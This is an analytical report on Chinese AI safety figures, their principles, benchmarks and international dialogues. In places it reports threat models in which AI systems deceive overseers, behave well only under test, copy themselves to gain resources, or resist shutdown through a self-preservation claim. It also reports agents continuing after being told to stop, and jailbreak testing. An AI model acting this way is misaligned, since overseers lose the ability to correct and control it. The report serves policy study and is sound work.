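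They also want human values to develop together with those of AGI and superintelligence until both sides can share a society. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which Zeng wrote with Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun at the Center for Long-term AI, is the first draft of the terms for that society. It contains 11 principles for AGI and superintelligence, six for humans and five for both. AI should respect people's privacy, avoid bias against them and never stand by while they come to harm. People should respect the privacy of AGI and should not threaten its survival for their own benefit unless the AGI puts human existence at extreme risk.

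Zeng's proposals for governments are more conventional. In 2023 he suggested a Global AI Safety Committee open to every country. In November 2026 he told Guangming Online, a state news site, that countries should notify each other of AI safety incidents, so that the same accident doesn't happen in one country after another. He also asked whether governments could, as a public service, warn companies about hazards and help fix them.

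### Whether the ethics supplies premises

Two of Zeng's arguments rest on ethical claims. The first is that something without understanding cannot be a responsible agent and so should not make decisions for people. The second is that people who want a stronger being to treat them well should treat weaker ones well. The remedy is ethical too. Zeng and colleagues borrow from Wang Yangming, a sixteenth-century Chinese philosopher who taught that the mind in itself is neither good nor evil and that both appear when intentions form. They argue that AI likewise has neither good nor evil in it before training and acquires both from human data. Training on human feedback is supposed to teach AI to tell one from the other, but they think it cannot, because knowing the difference requires understanding and understanding requires a self.

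Zeng was working on AI ethics before he made any of his statements on extinction, so he did not add the ethics later to make his warnings respectable. The Beijing AI Principles already contained the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis", and his slides from November 2020, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), used the idea in their title.

Routine ethics committee work contributes much less to Zeng's case about extinction risk. Both arguments for that risk would stand without the principles on fair algorithms, informed consent and jobs. Privacy and bias reappear in the symbiosis principles as duties that people and AGI owe each other, but these duties are part of the proposed settlement, not reasons to expect a catastrophe. Zeng's moral philosophy is therefore part of his case about risk, while his work on fairness and privacy is mostly separate from it. This partly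 supports the one-community hypothesis, because his writing connects the two subjects, but it does so through an unusual theory of his own that other people on ethics committees need not share.

### The case against artificial empathy

Zeng's remedy could produce the danger he wants to prevent. An AI with a self may have interests of its own, and an AI that understands other minds is better equipped to deceive them. Under the symbiosis principles, AGI should protect its own existence, provided that it does not endanger people and the law has not condemned it. Many safety researchers fear this trait because a system that tries to survive has a reason to resist being switched off. The Governance Committee's 2021 norms, to which Zeng contributed, give people the right to halt an AI system at any time. That right seems hard to reconcile fully with an AGI's claim to legal protection.

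Zeng and colleagues admit part of this. They cite evidence that language models can already plant false beliefs in other agents, and they say there is no guarantee that a superintelligence would live in harmony with people. They propose combining the safeguards. Fixed limits and real-time human oversight would restrain an AI that misused its insight, and empathy would guide it where no rule applied.

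That answer is sensible for present systems but circular for a superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues want empathy because oversight will eventually fail, and they want oversight because insight into other minds can be used to manipulate them. Once oversight fails, only empathy is left, and nobody could check that it was genuine. Checking would be even harder if human values were changing too, since people would have no fixed standard for telling moral progress from successful persuasion.

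The approach then depends on whether a character formed early would survive later self-improvement, which the mirror and pain experiments cannot test. Zeng himself lists as a long-term risk that AI that can evolve might "evolve to change its goal".

Zeng can still argue that a superintelligence with no concern for people, restrained only by rules it can outwit, would be at least as dangerous as one whose concern might fade. This is a good reason to study artificial empathy, but not a reason to expect it to be enough. Zeng does not appear to think it is enough yet. On a panel in April 2026, which MIRI quotes, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe from catastrophe.

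### Tests of current models

Zeng's institute also tests AI systems that already exist. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, evaluated 22 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen families. Zeng is the last of the 21 authors and one of the two corresponding ones. The benchmark has 20 broad areas, divided into 94 kinds of risk:

- seven areas of fundamental safety, including privacy, hate speech, misinformation and AI agents that take risky actions on their own;
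- five areas of extended safety: robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risk;
- eight areas for particular sectors, such as health care, education, finance and employment.

The team tested the models with direct questions and tasks, then repeated tests using five kinds of jailbreak, or prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. A lower score means a safer model. In the overall ranking of 18 of the models, the Claude models were safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT families level with them or close behind. Gemini and Llama models were less consistent under attack. On fundamental safety, Llama models seemed robust in the direct tests, but jailbreaks raised their failure rate at least several-fold. The Claude models' failure rates barely rose, and in some cases fell.

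Nearly all the models did well on familiar harms and on the sector tests. They did much worse on risky autonomy, scientific research, robots, social manipulation and existential risk. When acting as agents, some continued towards a goal after a person had told them to stop. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had years to train models against hate speech and privacy leaks, but not against the newer dangers. That is plausible, but the newer tests may also be harder, in which case scores can't be compared across areas. The models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

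DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the original, which Tong and colleagues took as support for a trade-off between performance and safety. Zeng later told Guangming Online, in November 2026, that research had shown a model can become highly safe with no real loss of problem-solving ability, and he rejected the idea that safety and development need balancing. Both claims could be true, because making a model reason better may damage its safeguards even if adding safeguards doesn't damage its reasoning. But the DeepSeek result gives companies reason not to assume that a model will stay safe as they improve its performance.

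Zeng told a forum on AI ethics and governance in Beijing on 25 July 2026 that his team had catalogued 176 types of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in large models so far, according to *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026). He regarded the rest as largely hidden risks. They might equally be behaviours that models do not have, and it is impossible to tell from the figure alone. Zeng also used this ethics forum to recommend the same self-perception and empathy that he prescribes for superintelligence.

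The benchmark is better evidence for the one-community hypothesis than Zeng's list of posts, because most of its authors are not well known. Researchers at his institute tested for hate speech, workplace harms, self-replication and loss of control in a single project. But Zeng directs the institute and holds both kinds of post, so the breadth may reflect his choice rather than common practice in the field.

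### The World Internet Conference programme

Zeng has co-chaired the AI committee of the World Internet Conference since 2024. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing that holds a yearly summit in the town of Wuzhen, and its founders include China's national computer emergency response team, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the future of AI, lead the committee's safety and governance programme, which Beijing-AISI helps to organise.

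*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the programme's earlier report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, covers both major global risks and equal access to AI. Using OECD data, it reports about 400 recorded AI incidents in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. Some of the rise must come from wider use of AI and more press coverage, so the figures are weak evidence that individual systems have become more dangerous.

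The report's political position is close to Beijing's. Zeng and colleagues want a global system centred on the UN, and they criticise export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking. The contributors include specialists in law, ethics and technical safety, among them Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Yang Yaodong of Peking University, who also co-wrote *Super Co-alignment*. Contributors may have done no more than send comments.

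On 20 March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting in Beijing on the safety risks of frontier AI. More than 50 experts joined the committee's members, in person or online, to discuss his draft outline for a new report, according to the World Internet Conference. They came from UNESCO, the OECD, universities and companies including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. Xue Lan spoke as an adviser to the committee, another example of the overlapping membership of these bodies. The two vice-chairs who spoke came from the cybersecurity companies QiAnXin and 360. The Chinese word anquan means both "security" and "safety", so a meeting on anquan can include cybersecurity specialists as well as people worried about extinction.

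The organisers planned to publish a report each year, starting at the 2026 Wuzhen summit. The first came out there as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, according to *前沿AI以后发展成超级智能，真的会反噬人类生存吗？* (数码评审团, 2026), an AI-generated article and so a weak source. For risks that are widespread and hard to reverse, the report reportedly recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release and setting capability thresholds in advance. It also recommends that people keep the ability to take over a system, roll it back or shut it down.

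## Xue Lan: chair of the ethics drafters and participant in safety dialogues

Xue Lan chairs the committee that wrote China's AI governance principles, and he has signed three of the IDAIS statements on extreme risk. He studies public policy, innovation, global governance and crisis management, and he usually treats AI as a problem of public administration, in which a technology changes faster than the institutions meant to manage it. Xue connects ethics with catastrophe because the same institutions have to deal with both, a more practical link than Zeng's theory of how machines might come to care about people.

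### His posts

Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and joined Tsinghua in 1996, according to his official biography, Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue*. He helped to run Tsinghua's school of public policy and management from 2000 to 2018, eventually as dean. He now heads Schwarzman College and the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). His main posts outside the university are:

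- **State:** counsellor of the State Council, chair of the Governance Committee, co-convener of a State Council group that evaluates public administration as an academic discipline, and member of the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology;
- **UN:** member of the Committee of Experts on Public Administration, member of the first leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum (the UN's forum on internet policy), and board member of the Sustainable Development Solutions Network;
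- **Safety:** IDAIS signatory and, according to MIRI, one of the leaders of CnAISDA.

Several of these posts have little to do with either AI ethics or catastrophic AI risk, as the expert-pool hypothesis predicts. But Xue studies public administration and development policy, so whoever chose him for those posts chose a specialist. His AI posts need more explanation. Each post probably also helps him get the next. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue*, for example, introduces him to an international audience by listing his Chinese AI committee, his other UN posts and his fellowship at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

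### Agile governance

Xue rejects the idea that a technology determines its own effects on society. His main example, in a speech to a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy, was the car (Xue, 2026, *Xue Lan on AI Governance*). For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were a novelty for the rich. They became ordinary transport between about 1910 and 1945, once prices had fallen and roads, petrol stations, loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws had developed to support them. After the Second World War they changed the shape of American cities and the politics of oil.

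Xue compares today's large language models to the engines of early cars, with the roads and traffic laws still missing. He wants rules on who owns data and who is liable when a medical or driving system fails, along with audits, certification and controlled trials. He wants these institutions to turn fairness, transparency and explainability into measurable, enforceable requirements "rather than slogans that exist only at the level of principle". This criticism could apply to his own committee's 2019 principles, which came with no enforcement procedure.

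The difficulty is speed. Governments make laws slowly and carefully, while AI can change within months, which Xue calls the pacing problem. His answer is agile governance, which has three parts in the version of his remarks that his institute published, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026):

1. Regulators act quickly, accept that their rules will have holes, and update them later.
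2. Governments and companies stop playing cat and mouse and address risks together.
3. Regulators avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except when there is clear danger to the public interest.

This approach is sensible for frequent, reversible harms. If a rule on labelling fake videos has a loophole, people will exploit it, officials will notice and the next version can close it. The approach is much less suitable for a model that escapes human control, because there may be no chance to fix the rule afterwards. The comparison with cars has the same weakness, because societies learned to write traffic laws from a great many crashes.

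Xue's exception for clear danger gives regulators some room to be stricter. But the danger from a frontier model may not be clear until it is too late, and the companies that know the most about it have commercial reasons not to share that information. Agile governance therefore needs a way to decide in advance which risks are too serious for trial and error.

### AI safety as a global public good

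Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Markets supply too little of such goods, so governments usually intervene, but there is no world government to supply global public goods.

Xue and the other signatories at Venice applied this idea to AI safety in September 2024. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for humanity, and that the science needed to control very advanced systems did not yet exist. They wanted states to cooperate on safety even if those states competed over AI in other ways. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* summarises their three proposals: international agreements and institutions for emergencies, a framework for developers to give assurances of safety, and more money for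 safety research, including ways to verify what developers and states claim. According to Noema, they also suggested that countries could make market access depend on compliance with global standards.

Xue has also made the argument in his own name, in a discussion on the theory page of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. He said a technical flaw in one country could trigger chain reactions around the world, so it is no use for each country to look after only itself. He said countries should develop safety technology together, agree on standards and arrange how to coordinate in emergencies. Tracking People's Daily has a translation in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*.

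The argument that safety is a public good works well for safety knowledge. Once someone publishes a good test for deception in AI models, every laboratory can use it, and a country is safer if its rivals do too. The argument is harder to apply to restraint, because a company that delays a model to make it safer bears the cost, while its competitors share the benefit and may take its customers. The argument explains why there is too little safety, but not how to get competitors to share that cost.

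In the same discussion, Xue acknowledged that countries had agreed to act on climate change when relations were fairly good, whereas AI developed just as geopolitical tensions were rising. He also complained that the many international bodies working on AI have overlapping and even conflicting rules, which are expensive to follow and achieve little.

The phrase "global public good" can also refer to AI itself. At the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2026, Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science who was on the same panel as Xue, called for wider access to AI, saying it should become a global public good and not belong to one country or company. Xue also wants wider access. He told a UN consultation the same month that controlling risk and promoting development were "mutually reinforcing dimensions of the same agenda", according to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global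 Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026). The two often do reinforce each other, because a country with no experts of its own can neither use AI well nor regulate it. But if a failure anywhere can endanger everyone, giving more countries powerful systems also creates more places where a failure can start. Training and shared standards would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### The 2024 paper on extreme risks

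*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a *Science* paper that Xue and Gao Qiqi co-wrote with more than 20 others, is probably the most detailed account of catastrophic risk that Xue has put his name to. Their co-authors included Bengio, Hinton, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Xue's school printed the text with a Chinese translation a week after publication, in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

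The authors thought that AI might outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next. They described how people could then lose control of it:

1. Developers train a system with rewards that only roughly match what they want, on data that cannot cover every situation. The system may therefore pursue goals that nobody intended.
2. To advance those goals, it could win people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy itself to servers around the world.
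3. It might not need to scheme at all, because companies, governments and armies could hand it important roles for the sake of efficiency.
4. Control could then be impossible to recover, and the outcome could be mass death and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

The third step is closest to Xue's field, because it requires only that institutions make bad decisions under competitive pressure. But the paper has too many authors for anyone to safely credit him with a particular passage.

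The abstract lists social harms first among the risks, before malicious use and loss of control. The paper warns that AI could worsen social injustice, undermine stability, and make mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance easier. It treats these as problems that more capable AI would make worse, not as a separate subject. Ethics gets less attention in the detailed proposals. One of the nine research problems, "inclusive AI development", is about reducing bias and including the values of the many groups that AI affects. The others mostly concern oversight, robustness, dangerous capabilities and similar technical questions. The governance proposals do not mention bias.

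The authors estimated that only 1–3% of publications on AI were about safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on the nine problems and on "safety and ethical use". They also wanted governments to introduce:

- expert regulators with enough money and authority to act quickly;
- protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reports of incidents, and full access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development;
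- safety cases, in which developers present evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers already do;
- legal liability for harms that developers could have foreseen and prevented;
- strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress slows.

The automatic requirements help with the main weakness of agile governance, because officials would agree on the threshold before the danger appeared. Safety cases are harder to reconcile with Xue's preference for nudges, because the developer bears the burden of proof and a regulator who rejects a safety case has to be willing to stop the product.

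The Chinese translation leaves out whistleblower protection and incident reporting but keeps the warning about pervasive surveillance. The omission may have been ordinary editing rather than a political choice, because the translators also shortened other passages, including one about the cost of the supercomputers used for training.

### Capitol Hill, April 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue and Zeng to take part by video in a panel on existential risk with the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT and the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The event took place in Washington on the evening of 29 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety, while both parties usually treated AI as a race, according to Axios' *Sanders splits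 with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders opened by asking whether people who gave AI a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity were exaggerating. Tegmark and Krueger thought the danger was greater than that. Zeng agreed that the danger was real, and mentioned that he, Tegmark and Xue had supported a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence. Xue did not comment on this.

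Sanders asked Xue whether the international community had come together effectively to address the threat. Xue replied that its efforts were "not enough and not very effective", and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the pacing problem and geopolitics. Sanders did not ask him the extinction question. In the transcript only the other three panellists answered it, although Broadband Breakfast reported that all four had endorsed the extinction warnings.

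Xue next answered a question about how China regulates AI risk. He explained agile governance and then described how the rules had developed. The principles from the committee he and Zeng had worked on came first, followed by general laws on personal information, data and cybersecurity, then rules for particular technologies such as generative AI, and finally voluntary commitments by companies. He admitted that the system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". When Sanders asked about children, Xue talked about internet rules and fake news.

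Near the end of the panel on human extinction, Xue asked to add something on geopolitics. He called the idea of a US–China race an "inaccurate narrative", since a new company from somewhere else could overtake the present leaders. He proposed that the two countries find "safe zones" for cooperation, starting with safety standards and technology, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He also wanted them to help poorer countries. The only prospect he called frightening during the panel was that a few countries and companies would have the most powerful tools and everyone else would have nothing.

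Zeng said much more about catastrophe. He called AI a mirror, because his institute had found a human counterpart for each of the 94 types of risk in its benchmark. He also doubted that anyone can build a mathematically safe AI, citing the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of proof and computation. That work does not support so strong a conclusion, because it shows that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it is safe. Engineers can still prove specific properties of a specific program. The practical obstacles are that nobody has a mathematical definition of safe behaviour, and that today's models are too large and opaque to analyse in this way.

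I-AIIG's version of the discussion includes a question missing from the transcript, in which Sanders quotes an earlier lecture by Xue on geopolitical rivalry. Xue's written answer closely matches what he said that night, so he had probably prepared from questions received in advance. It also proposes "protocols for emergencies", where the transcript has only "protocols". A separate I-AIIG news report, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), presents the warning as a joint one from all four experts. Xue's own institute was therefore willing to associate him with it publicly, even though he had not discussed extinction himself.

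Some reaction in the United States was hostile. Fox News described the guests as "Chinese AI governance officials", and a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Xue holds official advisory posts, but he was on the panel as a professor.

### People's Daily, July 2026

Yang Qiaochu of People's Daily interviewed Xue around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the newspaper published the interview at the end of July. Pekingnology (2026) translated it, including Yang's questions. Many of the questions invited praise for China, which Xue often gave. He said no other country was as proactive as China in guiding the development of AI, and that there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present.

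He was also more explicit about loss of control than he had been in Washington. Yang asked whether China's approach to governance was meant to respond to problems or prevent them. Xue answered by dividing AI risk into misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society. He called loss of control the "most concerning" of the three, although Yang had not asked him to rank them. He added that misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, whereas systemic effects were only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a large scale. Critics of the 2023 pause letter would say the opposite, that social harms are the present problem and loss of control is speculation.

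Later the two discussed whether AI could be a partner to people. Xue said humanity must keep ultimate control. He then mentioned the growing concern that frontier models "may already have entered a dangerous phase", and said people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. Yang asked whether a pause could work. Xue did not answer directly, but described a stage "that must be avoided", in which AI keeps improving itself in a cycle without human engineers, so that no one can know how capable it will become.

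He was reporting other people's interest in a pause, not calling for one. The remark about self-improvement was his own, and it is close to the red line he had signed in Beijing in 2024.

Much of the rest was about present harms and development. Xue warned that people might hand their thinking over to machines, and said they must never delegate value judgements to AI. He said the wealth from AI should not go only to the companies that make it. He expected poorer countries to find many uses for the technology, and Chinese companies to profit from helping them. He defended the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a complement to the UN, not a replacement for it. According to DW, 29 countries had just signed the organization's founding agreement.

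At the same conference, Xi Jinping had made his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI, as a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* observed. That may have made the interview easier to print, since editors at a Party newspaper have less reason to be nervous about a subject once the Party's leader has raised it. But Xue's interest in the subject predates Xi's speech, as he had co-written the *Science* paper more than two years earlier.

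### Foreign and Chinese audiences

Five of Xue's appearances in 2026 allow a rough comparison. In one, a talk at the China Development Forum, he discussed AI agents. According to the China Development Research Foundation, which organised the forum, he cited a study in which 36.8% of 3,984 add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular agent tool, had security problems. He also discussed agents' errors and effect on jobs, and recommended limiting what agents can access, monitoring them constantly, and retraining workers.

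| Occasion | Audience | Present harms | Development | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Development Forum, March | Officials, executives and scholars, Chinese and foreign | Misuse of agents, errors, lost jobs | Orderly innovation | Not in the organisers' summary |
| UN consultation, March | Governments and others | None named | Sustainable Development Goals | "Potential risks", not specified |
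| Capitol Hill, April | American public and politicians | Children online, fake news | Unequal access, which he called frightening | Guardrails and joint safety work |
| People's Daily, July | Chinese newspaper readers | Misuse, passive thinking, unequal wealth | Uses in poorer countries, gains for Chinese companies | Loss of control, which he called the most concerning risk |
| Tsinghua conference, published in July | Chinese academics | Liability, fairness, changing occupations | Main subject | None, though people should keep ultimate control |

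Xue warns Chinese audiences about catastrophe as well as foreign ones, and he gave his clearest warning of the year in Chinese, to the Party's own newspaper. Some of the contrast with what he said in Washington comes from the questions, since Sanders asked him about institutions and the other three about extinction. But Yang had not asked about loss of control either when Xue first brought it up. The timing may also have mattered, because Xi spoke about the risk in the three months between the two occasions.

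Xue talked about development on all five occasions, but about catastrophic risk on only some of them. Whether he raises catastrophic risk seems to depend more on the subject of the event than on the nationality of the audience. Pekingnology dates the publication of the Tsinghua speech to 30 July, about when the People's Daily interview came out. Both were for Chinese audiences, yet in the speech Xue mentioned artificial general intelligence only to criticise people who think that better technology will bring growth by itself.

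The clearest difference between what Xue says in China and abroad is in how he talks about politics. In Washington he was modest about China's rules, did not criticise the United States and rejected the idea of a race between the two. On the theory page of People's Daily, he accused "a few countries" of trying to monopolise AI through technological blockades, and said the leading powers were "not 'cooperators' but 'competitors'", as Tracking People's Daily translates it. The two positions are compatible if the first describes how he wants governments to think and the second describes how they now behave. But an American who heard only the first and a Chinese reader who saw only the second would have rather different ideas of how likely he thinks cooperation is.

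## Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin: warnings of catastrophe from computer scientists

Zeng and Xue hold state posts connected with AI ethics. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin apparently do not, but they have done at least as much to organise warnings about catastrophic risk in China. They founded IDAIS in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Yao and Zhang are the only Chinese scientists known to have taken part in all five of its meetings.

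### Two careers without an ethics committee

Yao is a theoretical computer scientist and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He is dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI, both at Tsinghua, and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Zhang was president of the internet company Baidu before he became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

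Neither man was among the seven members of the Governance Committee in 2019. Their short biographies from IDAIS and Tsinghua do not mention a seat on any state ethics committee, though they may omit one.

They do have ties to the people who hold those seats. Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute for AI governance, and Zhang is a member, according to Tsinghua University. Yao is also one of CnAISDA's leaders, as MIRI notes. Though he holds no ethics post, he has access to senior politicians. In July 2025 he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, according to Concordia AI.

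### The five dialogues

At each dialogue, scientists and governance specialists spend a few days agreeing on a joint statement. At the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, they then presented their statements to senior officials and company executives. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

The table groups the Chinese signatories by institution, using the lists from IDAIS.

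| Meeting | Main demand | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Register and audit powerful models, and shut down any that cross a red line | Tsinghua: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin; Chinese Academy of Sciences: Zeng Yi; BAAI: Zhang HongJiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI development | Tsinghua: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan; Chinese Academy of Sciences: Zeng Yi; BAAI: Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan; Peking University: Yang Yaodong; companies: Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning; former vice foreign minister Fu Ying |
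| Venice, September 2024 | Treat AI safety as a global public good | Tsinghua: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, He Tianxing, Tang Jie; Chinese Academy of Sciences: Zeng Yi; BAAI: Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan; Shanghai AI Laboratory: Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao; Peking University: Yang Yaodong; Fu Ying |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Keep AI that can deceive people under human control | Tsinghua: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Xu Wei, He Tianxing; Fudan: Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong; Shanghai AI Laboratory: Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie; China Academy of Information and Communications Technology: Wei Kai, Hu Naying; companies: Zhu Yibo, Tian Tian; Concordia AI: Brian Tse; Fu Ying |
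| London, April 2026 | Prevent the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological attacks | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, at least |

One version of the Venice list leaves out Zhang Ya-Qin, although he helped convene the meeting. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) also places him there.

Only four of the 19 signatories at Oxford were Chinese, compared with 13 of 24 in Beijing and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Some of the new signatories came through the organisers. Xu Wei and He Tianxing, for example, each work at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Yao is dean of both. The lists are therefore a poor sample of Chinese opinion, but they show that concern about catastrophe extends beyond people with national ethics posts to younger technical researchers and company scientists.

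The Oxford signatories said AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". Their full statement is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre. They wanted governments to be able to immediately shut down a dangerous system and every copy of it. Shutting down every copy is very hard once people have downloaded a model to their own computers. They also wanted compulsory registration, including for copies of open-source models, but that would help only if the copies' owners cooperated.

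In Beijing they spelled out the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These include unapproved self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, and deception. The red line on deception means that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or is likely to cross the other lines. The other lines depend on this one, because a model that can hide a dangerous ability will pass a test for it. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

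Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #13* that two of the company signatories, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, had not previously expressed major concerns about frontier AI. It added that their signatures did not commit either company to any concrete measures.

The idea of safety as a global public good appeared in the English version of the Oxford statement almost a year before Venice. The Chinese version had only "common interest" (共同利益). At Venice the Chinese term became 公共产品 ("public good"), so the idea would have looked newer to Chinese readers than to English ones.

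The Venice signatories also asked for stronger evidence. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model, so developers of the most capable systems should produce a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. For models above a warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve this analysis before any further training.

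Concordia AI observed that the earlier statements had described the risks as mostly in the future, but by the Shanghai meeting the signatories thought some of the danger had arrived. Their examples of systems evading control are good evidence that deception is a practical problem, but weaker evidence that a model could escape altogether, because it would also have to obtain computing power and avoid being found.

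### From loss of control to misuse

The London statement is the first of the five to focus on what people might do with AI. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They said that some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could still keep it from affecting whole societies. The prediction will be easy to check when the year ends in April 2027.

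On cyberattacks, their main proposals were:

- thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, under a legal agreement and not only voluntary promises;
- early access for trusted defenders, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them;
- identity checks for users of the most dangerous models.

The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, frontier models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting to outperforming them. The signatories called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also wanted developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they admitted that this would only slow its spread. The request to open-weight developers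 is significant in China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models in this form.

The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The difference is probably a translator's mistake.

The Oxford signatories had already warned that AI might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, and they put this before loss of control. The London statement emphasized misuse more, as its treatment of cyberattacks shows. The Beijing red line covered AI that autonomously carries out a damaging attack, while the London signatories were worried mostly about criminals and terrorists using AI to attack. Loss of control appears only near the end of the London statement, among the later dangers for which the present trouble should serve as a warning.

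The signatories' stated reason is that the cyber threat is the most immediate. Diplomacy may be another reason, since the United States and China can both fear an attack on a power grid without agreeing about superintelligence. The signatories said both countries had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Misuse also fits easily within the older meaning of anquan as security against attack, and Chinese officials who find talk of runaway AI far-fetched already have colleagues who work on hacking and disease.

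Yao has also warned of the biological danger outside IDAIS. He and Zeng both signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Its signatories warned that someone could use AI to design a pathogen as damaging as COVID-19, or much more so, possibly within a few years if developers and governments did not build enough safeguards. Yao, who has no known ethics post, took the same public position here as Zeng, who has many.

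### Yao's argument about missing guarantees

Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reports an interview with Yao at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than expected, and that AI safety was especially important because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design, the kind of computer science that made him famous.

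Developers cannot prove how a large language model will behave in the way a theorist can prove that a sorting program will put every possible list in order, or that breaking a certain code would require solving a problem mathematicians believe to be very hard. They train the model on data and find out how it behaves mostly by testing it, and they can test only a tiny fraction of the situations in which it will be used.

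Deception makes this worse. According to a video transcript on FindTube, a speaker in Washington quoted Yao as saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The quotation is second-hand and the speaker did not give the occasion, but the claim is close to the Shanghai statement Yao signed. If he is right, testing becomes less reliable as models become more capable, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Developers usually rely on testing in place of a guarantee, and it would stop working when they most needed one.

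The word "will" is too strong. Intelligence makes a model better at deception, but the model would also need a reason to deceive, either an aim that its developers would object to or training that happened to reward misleading them. The Shanghai signatories wrote only that future systems "may" deceive people, which is easier to defend.

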